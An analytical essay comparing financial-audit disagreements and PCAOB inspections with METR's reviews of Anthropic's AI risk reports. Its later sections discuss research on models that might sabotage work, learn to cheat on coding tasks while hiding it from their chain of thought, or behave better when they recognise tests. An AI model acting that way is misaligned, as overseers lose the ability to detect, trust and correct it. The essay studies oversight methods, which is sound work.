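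The way managers talk about a problem can matter as well as the rating they give it. Wolfe and colleagues recruited 106 senior auditors from one of the Big 4 accounting firms. Each auditor read a case about a manufacturer, including a conversation between an auditor and a manager, and then assessed two instances in which a control had not worked as it should. The researchers varied two things:

- The manager either conceded a deficiency but called it inconsequential, or denied that there was any deficiency.
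- The problem was either a breach of IT security or a breakdown in a manual control.

In every version, employees had failed to follow procedures, and the lapse could have contributed to an error that was more than inconsequential. When the problem was an IT breach, auditors who heard a concession rated the manager's explanation as more adequate, management as less at fault, and the deficiency as less significant than auditors who heard a denial did. For manual controls, it made no difference whether the manager conceded or denied.

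A manager's admission of a small fault gave auditors no reason to think an error was less likely or would be smaller. It led to milder ratings only for IT problems. Brown suggests this may be because the technology made management seem less to blame for the failure. A manager who admits a small fault may therefore get a milder rating than one who has the same fault but admits nothing.

Promises can have a similar effect. Brown describes a 2011 experiment by Wolfe and Mauldin that compared managers who had broken a promise to perform a control with managers who had misunderstood how the control worked. Auditors rated the broken promise about twice as severe, unless the manager offered to perform the control again. But the year had already ended, so the offer could not fix the controls for the period under audit.

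Managers can also sway auditors by choosing which numbers to show them. In Business' *Outside Auditors and the Inside Truth* describes research in which Newton and his co-authors gave auditors estimates of a company's possible expenses. Auditors who received a set that supported the company's preferred figure were more than twice as likely to approve that figure as those who received a more representative set, even though both groups knew the full range in advance. The auditors were judging an accounting estimate rather than a control, but managers could sway judgments of controls in the same way by choosing which past failures to show the auditor.

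Auditors have some defence against this. Kaplan, O'Donnell and Arel (2008), whom Brown cites, found that favourable assessments from management swayed experienced auditors less than inexperienced ones. Auditors also seem to allow for motive. *The Interplay of Management Incentives and Audit Committee Communication on Auditor Judgment* (Brown and Popova, 2016), an experiment with 58 auditors, found that auditors documented more points in management's favour when managers had less reason to influence them. Pressure to please the client can also make auditors warier. In Hoang and Aghazadeh's study of 85 auditors from large international firms, those under such pressure took a client's confidence as a sign of attempted persuasion, according to *CFO.com* (Tulane's Freeman School, 2015).

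Auditors also seem harder to sway when the problem looks serious. Brown asked 83 auditors to comment on scheduling suggestions for an audit, worded so that some auditors would naturally agree and others would object. All of them then assessed a control problem that managers had given the milder of two plausible grades. The auditors who had been agreeing found the managers' explanation more adequate and saw less risk in the problem, but the effect was minimal when the problem might have been a material weakness.

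These experiments explain why auditors sometimes accept a mild rating, but not why managers choose one. Because auditors sometimes give in, the recorded gap between managers' and auditors' ratings is probably smaller than it would be if the two assessed the controls independently.

This influence should be strong at AI labs, because a reviewer who starts from the lab's risk report learns the lab's rating before forming their own. Because labs' safeguards are technical, reviewers may also treat small flaws that a report admits with the same leniency that Wolfe and colleagues found for IT breaches.

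### Controls that outsiders overlook

Sometimes managers give a milder rating because they know more. In the example of the unrecorded discounts, the managers might put the chance of a missed error at 10% because an employee phones the largest customers each quarter to confirm what they owe. A customer with a discount would dispute the full price, and the company would correct its accounts. An auditor who didn't know about these calls would reasonably put the chance higher.

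Small companies are especially likely to have such controls. The PCAOB tells auditors that these companies may meet their objectives by other means, for instance because they have too few accountants to divide up the work, and that they may keep less formal records. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, analysed confidential PCAOB data and found that auditors' failure to detect relevant controls helps explain why material weaknesses go unreported. In those cases the auditors were too lenient because they didn't know about the controls, so an outsider's ignorance can also work in the company's favour.

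Managers who know of a helpful control can tell the auditor about it. The auditor can then test whether the quarterly calls took place and whether they would catch a $12 million error. If the calls would catch it, the auditor should lower the estimate, but if they cover only customers who account for a tenth of sales, the managers should raise theirs. A disagreement that arises because managers know more should shrink once the two sides talk, so one that persists probably has another cause.

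AI labs also know about safeguards that outsiders don't, but they may have good reason not to describe them, since the details could help someone get around the safeguards. A reviewer may then struggle to tell an honest lab with strong evidence from a lab with weak evidence.

### The disagreements to expect at AI labs

Reviewers who work mainly from a lab's own report will probably rarely contradict its conclusion outright, because they are unlikely to find a failure the lab missed and have no record of past catastrophes to check the lab's estimate against.

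Severity gaps and support gaps are likely to be more common, because a reviewer can dispute a rating or the strength of an argument without new facts. Detection gaps are likely to appear mainly where outsiders test the models and safeguards directly. This prediction would be wrong if reviewers who had only read a lab's report often rejected its overall rating.

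## How often the outside opinion is wrong

Comparing managers' reports with auditors' shows which group is harsher, but auditors can also miss weaknesses. The two almost always publish the same conclusion, and comparing their reports can't reveal a weakness that both missed. To find such cases, researchers and regulators have looked at accounts that companies later had to correct and at the audit files that PCAOB inspectors review.

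### Companies that restated with a clean opinion

In a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel compared auditors' opinions with restatements. About 3,874 companies had an auditor's opinion on their controls for 2014, and 231 of those opinions (6.0%) were adverse. But 438 of the companies (11.3%) restated accounts from earlier years. For more than 76% of those 438, or at least 330 companies, auditors called the controls effective for the year in which the company announced the restatement.

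The PCAOB treats a restatement that corrects a material error as a sign of a material weakness, because working controls should have caught the error before publication. It isn't proof, partly because the company may have already fixed the control. A company that discovers in March 2014 that its 2012 accounts were wrong can repair the control by December and deserve a clean opinion for 2014. Companies also restate when regulators clarify an accounting rule, as happened with SPAC warrants.

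Even sound controls sometimes fail. Suppose each of the 3,874 companies had a 5% chance of letting a material error through in a given year, a chance most auditors would call remote. About 190 of them would then publish a material error that year, although none had a material weakness.

Some clean opinions were certainly wrong, because the auditors withdrew them. Franzel counted 33 clean opinions for 2013 that auditors later replaced with adverse ones, up from 22 for 2011. Several of these reversals came during or after a PCAOB inspection. The count is incomplete because an auditor has to replace an opinion only while investors are still relying on it, generally until the next year's opinion appears.

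### What companies disclosed before the errors came to light

Rice and Weber avoided the timing problem by looking at the control reports that companies had published alongside the faulty accounts. They explain in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2011), that they studied only companies that restated and that they could identify as having had control weaknesses at the time. According to DeFond and Lennox, only 32% of these companies had disclosed a related weakness in their control reports.

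DeFond and Lennox found even lower rates when they counted misstatements more broadly. Among clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) whose accounts later proved materially wrong, 19.9% had received an adverse opinion in 2005 and only 3.8% in 2010. The study included companies that never acknowledged a weakness, because it assumed that a material misstatement can only occur where a material weakness exists. That assumption is a little too strict, since sound controls sometimes fail, so the 3.8% probably understates how well auditors did.

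More recent figures are no better. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, cites research by the Center for Audit Quality covering 2013 to 2022. Only 8–26% of control reports issued before a material restatement identified the relevant problem, compared with 50–60% of those issued afterwards. Cunningham, who wants Congress to exempt more companies from the control audit, argues that control reports often identify problems only after the fact. The same figures could also support making the audits more thorough.

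All these studies start from errors that got through, which makes auditors look worse than they are. An auditor who finds a weakness will usually test the affected accounts more closely and may catch the error before the company publishes it. The company then has nothing to restate, so the auditor's success never enters the sample. Hindsight also biases the studies against auditors, because a company can hardly deny that its controls failed once an error is public, even if the fault had looked debatable before.

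Restatements don't expose weaknesses that have not yet caused an error. Franzel reports that SEC staff were surprised at how rarely managers identified a material weakness unless there had also been a material misstatement. She had also heard that auditors found it hard to convince clients that a weakness existed when there had been no misstatement. If so, many weaknesses that have not yet caused a misstatement probably go unreported.

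### What inspectors find in auditors' files

PCAOB inspectors judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion, so they can find fault with an audit even if no error has surfaced. At the Big Four, they found deficiencies in 16% of the control audits they inspected in 2010 (38 of 236) and 36% in 2013 (76 of 211), according to Franzel. The audits did not necessarily get worse, because inspectors began to concentrate on the evidence behind opinions on controls in 2010 and may have found faults that had existed for years.

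A deficiency of this kind resembles a support gap, because the opinion may still be right. The PCAOB often can't tell, since its inspectors see the auditor's files and not the company's books. For example, its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a lender with a team that independently reviewed the risk ratings of a sample of its loans each year. KPMG tested this control without considering that the team had not finished the year's reviews, though the ratings may have been accurate anyway.

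In another case, the missing work did matter. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), PwC tested no controls over a client's classification of its convertible debt. The client later concluded, independently of the inspection, that it had misclassified the debt. It restated its accounts and reported an additional material weakness, and PwC revised its opinion on the controls.

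Inspectors criticised 17% of the audits they inspected for inadequate testing of controls, but only 2% for misjudging how serious a known weakness was. This fits poorly with the view of auditors who, in interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, described critical findings as differences in professional judgment. If the findings were only that, they should also have had little effect on later opinions.

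Auditors gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their work. DeFond and Lennox followed each audit firm over time, using 13,933 opinions for fiscal 2010–2013, and controlled for trends that affected all firms. When a firm's deficiency rate went from among the lowest to among the highest, the predicted chance of a client receiving an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Firms could not have satisfied the inspectors just by giving more adverse opinions, because the inspectors criticised the testing and never the choice of opinion. Audit fees also rose at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that auditors were doing more work.

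Among Big Four clients with misstated accounts, the share that received an adverse opinion recovered from 3.8% in 2010 to 9.0% in 2013. Inspections therefore seem to have helped, but 91% of these companies still received a clean opinion in 2013.

### The sudden improvement in 2025

The latest inspection results are much better. Inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. These rates include deficiencies in auditing the accounts as well as the controls. For controls alone, the PCAOB's reports on KPMG, PwC and Deloitte (for Deloitte, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, 2026) describe deficiencies in 13 of 168 audits, also 8%.

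A clean opinion from a smaller firm often has weaker support. In 2025 the deficiency rate was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for 2024 across all the firms it inspected.

Inspectors mostly choose audits that they consider risky, so these rates may overstate the problem in ordinary audits. They also choose some at random and a few to examine a special topic. The reports on KPMG, PwC and Deloitte allow a comparison:

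| Audits with deficiencies | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for risk | 28 of 128 (22%) | 16 of 144 (11%) |
| Chosen at random or for a special topic | 9 of 43 (21%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |

In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies about as often in audits they had not chosen for risk, so picking difficult audits does not fully explain the high rate that year. By 2025 both rates had fallen, although the numbers in the second row are small.

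George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a deficiency rate of 14–17% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.

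Audit firms can confidentially challenge draft findings, first before the PCAOB's board and then at the SEC. The four reports on the 2024 inspections all had the same date, but those on the 2025 inspections had dates spread over nine weeks. Kramer suspects the board or the SEC removed some findings, though he admits this is speculation.

The audit firms may have improved, since their rates had already been falling. A change in how inspectors choose audits is a less likely explanation, at least at KPMG, PwC and Deloitte, where the mix of risk-based and random choices barely changed between 2024 and 2025. But the public can't tell better audits from more lenient inspections, because both lead to fewer findings.

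### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and research that DeFond and Lennox cite suggests that an auditor who gives an adverse opinion is more likely to lose the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Highly polluting plants in Gujarat must hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors did not take all of them.

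The trial covered 473 plants over two years, and about half of them followed new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

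Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on hiring more honest people. The plants under the new rules also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

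Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that repeat measurements do little if auditors still win business by being lenient, and that random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. They have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

The US system has repeat checks through PCAOB inspections, but it doesn't assign auditors at random or pay them from a central pool. The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays them and who checks their work, which may also matter for outside evaluators who rely on an AI lab for access. It is much weaker evidence about how much opinions on US companies would change under the same reforms. Auditing in Gujarat started from a far worse position, and a false pollution reading can be exposed by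 measuring the same chimney again, whereas no instrument can measure whether a control weakness is material.

### Adverse opinions as warnings of fraud

Despite these problems, an adverse opinion is a useful warning. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) covers 127 alleged accounting frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010, drawn from settled lawsuits and government enforcement actions. Adverse opinions preceded 36 of them (28%). The true share may be somewhat lower, because the study follows companies year by year and may count some frauds more than once.

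Donelson and colleagues matched each company that had an adverse opinion with a similar company that had none, in case adverse opinions simply went to riskier companies. Fraud was discovered within three years at 2.49% of the companies with adverse opinions and 0.92% of the others. The difference does not seem to arise because adverse opinions attract investigators, who then find frauds they would otherwise have missed. Only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the weaknesses in the auditor's opinion, and the result held without those three.

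Weaknesses predicted fraud only when they affected the whole company, as poorly trained accountants or unethical managers do, rather than a single process. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor gave an adverse opinion, only five were in an area where the auditor had reported a weakness. An investor who reads that a company lacks competent accountants should therefore be wary of all its figures.

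Still, no fraud came to light within three years at more than 97% of the companies with adverse opinions, and most of the frauds followed clean opinions. Auditors issued these opinions in 2004–2007, when they gave adverse ones more often than they did by 2010.

### What a clean opinion is worth

The chance that a company with a clean opinion has a material weakness depends on how many companies have material weaknesses and how many of those weaknesses auditors report. Nobody knows either number, but two versions of an invented example with 1,000 companies show how much they matter. In both, auditors give 64 adverse opinions, close to the real rate for 2014, and never give one by mistake.

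| | Auditors report 32% of weaknesses | Auditors report 64% of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a material weakness | 200 | 100 |
| Adverse opinions | 64 | 64 |
| Clean opinions | 936 | 936 |
| Clean opinions despite a weakness | 136 (15%) | 36 (4%) |

The first version uses Rice and Weber's 32%, which is probably too low because their sample leaves out the errors that auditors prevented. In that version, a clean opinion lowers the chance of a weakness only from 20% to 15%. In the second, it lowers the chance from 10% to 4%. A clean opinion gives an investor some comfort, but not enough to stop looking for problems, whereas an adverse opinion is good reason to believe a weakness exists. The audit may be more useful than the opinion, since managers often fix the problems an auditor finds before the year ends.

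The number of weaknesses that auditors report also depends on how their work is inspected. Auditors gave more adverse opinions to companies with misstated accounts after inspectors began to concentrate on control audits, and they could become less careful again if inspections weakened. The inspections therefore need checking too. A second team, independent of the PCAOB's board, could review a random sample of the same audits and compare its findings with the published ones. If it found many more deficiencies, the 2025 improvement would look more like lenient inspection than better auditing.

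Without such a team, Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors which findings disappeared between the draft and final inspection reports. The PCAOB allows audit firms to tell them. He also thinks Congress could require the PCAOB and the SEC to explain any changes.

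## How METR's reviews compare with Anthropic's own risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. These reviews are the closest counterpart in AI to the paired opinions of managers and auditors. Anthropic rated a risk and explained its reasoning, and METR gave its own view, usually after seeing some unpublished evidence.

Some of the reviews also preserve disagreements that managers and auditors would have settled before publishing. In March and May 2026, METR published two reviews of the same assessment, one of Anthropic's original text and one of a corrected version. Both times, it advised readers to use the review of the original.

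### October 2025: the pilot report on sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for making the kind of argument that the company's policy would require once its models became more capable. They asked whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

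They gave three general reasons. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and listed the obstacles to each.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers 16 claims one by one. METR agreed with 14 of them, including the overall rating, and "mostly" agreed with the other two: that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR found no flaw serious enough to overturn the report's conclusion.

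The main disagreement was about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives would have to plan in writing how to hide them, and that people or monitoring software would probably notice. METR replied that leaving a motive out of the written reasoning may take no planning, because training could make it a habit.

If Anthropic penalises a model whenever it catches the model cheating on programming tasks during training, the model might learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4 had not learned to hide its cheating was that mentions of cheating in its reasoning had fallen as fast as cheating in its code. Anthropic expected the mentions to fall faster in a model that was hiding something. METR thought it far from obvious which should fall faster,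 so the comparison proved little.

How worrying this is depends partly on how much Anthropic's training had put pressure on the chain of thought, which only Anthropic could know. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

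METR exposed this detection gap by asking a follow-up question, without testing a model. The question was enough because Anthropic had the information but had not examined it closely. But METR had few ways to catch a wrong answer that Anthropic did not correct itself. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and by publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

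Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team also reviewed the report. According to Bowman and colleagues, both teams endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR had read a draft of the internal review, so the two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be.

An early version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new, so at least 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed by the time the public could read the review or Anthropic's risk report. Readers who see only the final texts will therefore overestimate the quality of Anthropic's first draft.

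Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern. They thought more discussion might have settled some of the disputes, but published without waiting for a consensus. They also said the exercise led Anthropic to change how it trains its models, with changes intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

### March 2026: tests that a model might recognise

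Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, also concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed again, but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was to the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how well Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour catch the problems that exist.

The tests may lack sensitivity because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and may then behave better than it does in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one ordinary task out of 1,000, and a lab runs 5,000 tests. If the model can't tell tests from real work, the lab should see about five cases of misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the lab will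 see no misbehaviour about 60% of the time.

METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had failed to catch. None of it was dangerous, but it suggested that similar behaviour might still be undetected. A financial auditor who found a few small errors that a company's monthly check had missed would likewise trust the check less, even if the errors themselves didn't matter much.

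In addition to Anthropic's evidence, METR (2026) used its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete and preliminary results from evaluations it had not yet released. It said it was also more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Weeks of use without a known incident are evidence that a model doesn't often misbehave in obvious ways. They are much weaker evidence that it wouldn't sabotage something if it had an unusually good opportunity. A lab deciding whether to release the model doesn't have this evidence yet.

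By 3 March Anthropic had revised the report, and METR expected the public version to follow. The rating didn't change.

### May 2026: a survey with a missing answer

METR most sharply criticized the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR noted that this argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence: internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the model.

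METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey results were weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a negative. This can matter in a small survey. If 14 of 15 researchers answer no and one doesn't answer, a summary that reports 15 noes wrongly implies that everyone said no. A negative answer presumably meant that the model could not do the work in question, so the mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion. One such mistake is not evidence of bias, though, since a random mistake would favour the company half the time. It is better evidence that nobody at Anthropic had carefully checked the summary against the answers. Outside readers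 of the risk report could not have checked it either, because the survey was private.

A more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had mainly considered whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before that, which could also add to the danger. By the autumn, the speed-up had become the main issue.

If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because, since the model's release, its own evaluations had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of them.

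This is almost entirely a support gap, since Anthropic's answer was probably right but its evidence was inadequate. The gap still matters to readers because the same method may lead a lab to a wrong answer next time, when outsiders may not have months of public use to check it against.

METR's updated review assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey count and make other changes to the public text.

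### October 2026: a higher rating for misalignment

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" before METR reviewed the section. This shows that Anthropic does not always prefer the mildest available rating.

One of the eight claims behind the rating is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic does not know about, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained its current models, and the alignment assessment. It says that each of these four makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

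Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are unrelated, both checks will miss it one time in 25. But if they miss it in the same cases, such as when the model recognises that it is being tested, the chance stays at one in five. Anthropic's experience with earlier models came partly from the same kind of tests as its current assessment, so the two are probably not fully independent.

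Anthropic lists as one of the section's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR had raised this concern in October 2025 and again in March 2026. Its objections may have led Anthropic to be more candid about its uncertainty, but Anthropic's researchers also study the problem and could have added the limitation without prompting.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review of this section as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. Working only from the lab's internal report, they could question how Anthropic combined its four supports.

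### November 2026: just under a factor of two

The August report also covered automated research, and here METR disputed a specific judgment. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version of the policy has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
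- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk of a catastrophe is still low. But Anthropic's policy can require an outside review of models that cross it.

In its public report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

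METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied research progress at 1.97 times the old pace, just short of a doubling.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but also of 1.2. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

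This was a severity gap, because Anthropic and METR had the same figures but disagreed about whether they crossed the threshold. Managers and an auditor can similarly agree on the chance of an error and still disagree about whether it is "remote". Anthropic's doubt about its own estimate gave it an honest reason to say "not yet". METR objected that the evidence could not rule out that the threshold had already been crossed.

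The difference between the public and private wording is a separate problem, because both wordings were Anthropic's own. Company managers can also be less sure in private than in their annual report, but if they leave out a material weakness, the auditor must disclose it. Readers of the August report did not learn about the doubt it left out until METR reported it almost 12 weeks later.

Anthropic had also become less confident in the rest of the section. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the rating for automated research was still "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR's May review gives the February rating as "very low", so the rating may have risen by a step.

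### METR's own estimate of the speed-up

METR published a much larger piece of work alongside the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

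They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. It would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence is a calculation from test scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. The answer depends heavily on how one does the analysis:

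| Estimate | Speed relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of test scores, October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
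| METR's overall judgment, October | About 2 |

Treating the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution with 1.9 in the middle gives about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Even that estimate is too precise because, as Brinsa explains, the interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models in the analysis. METR also found that most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

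Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change.

These figures describe October, so they can't show whether the mid-July models had crossed the threshold. Their baseline may also be too low. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, so if Anthropic sustained a faster pace before March 2024, doubling the later pace would not reach the threshold.

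The threshold's second condition is also hard to apply. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate only to 1.8. Anthropic would then have been below the threshold if AI must account for the whole doubling, but at or above it if AI only needs to be the main cause. Brinsa quotes one researcher from METR's interviews who said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

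In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that this is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Models improve through better methods as well as more computing power. If the growth of computing power hasn't sped up, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers need computing power to test methods, and if this matters as much as their own work, their work must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times.

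Cotra's calculation shows that the polls are consistent with METR's estimate, but it is weak evidence for the estimate, because each step depends on an assumed number and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds up their work. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A better reason to take the estimate seriously is that METR had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that the released models' scores alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models' scores made this reading untenable. Without access to those scores, METR could easily have missed the change.

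METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who could see it might not find the question settled.

### What Anthropic replied

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

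Anthropic changed its position on the threshold within days. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public, in the first week of November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

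Here Anthropic accepts the classification without accepting METR's point about July. The policy allows this because a lab can meet the threshold through either what it observes or what it expects. But if the same wording applied to the August report, Anthropic may already have met the threshold then. Its private estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. If it also thought progress was still speeding up, it had reason to expect a doubling soon.

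Anthropic could answer that it thought its estimate was probably too high, and that three more months of data and newer models changed its expectations. Both may be true. But readers of the public report could not have judged either claim, because it said only "not yet by a factor of 2", without disclosing how close the estimate was to 2.

### The gaps by kind

The table covers the four reviews whose verdicts appear above, and so leaves out the October 2026 review of the misalignment section.

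| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Reason for the difference | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Opus 4 | Very low risk | Agreed | Weak argument that the model could not hide its motives | Support |
| | | | Training pressure that Anthropic first called negligible | Detection |
| March 2026: sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed | Tests that the model might recognise | Support |
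| | | | Minor misbehaviour that the tests missed | Detection |
| May 2026: automated research | Very low risk | Agreed, on other evidence | Weak survey, with one answer miscounted | Support |
| November 2026: automated research | Low risk; speed-up below a factor of 2 | Agreed that risk was low; threshold plausibly crossed | Same figures, different side of the line | Severity |

That makes three support gaps, two detection gaps and one severity gap. METR never rejected the overall risk rating. The miscounted answer is classed here as a support gap because the flaw was in the evidence, not in a model or a safeguard. Classing it as a detection gap instead would give two support gaps and three detection gaps.

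The mix is different in audit firms' files, where auditors had found most of the unfixed deficiencies themselves and often rated them more severely than managers had. Much of the difference is probably because auditors test controls, while METR mostly read Anthropic's arguments and asked questions about them.

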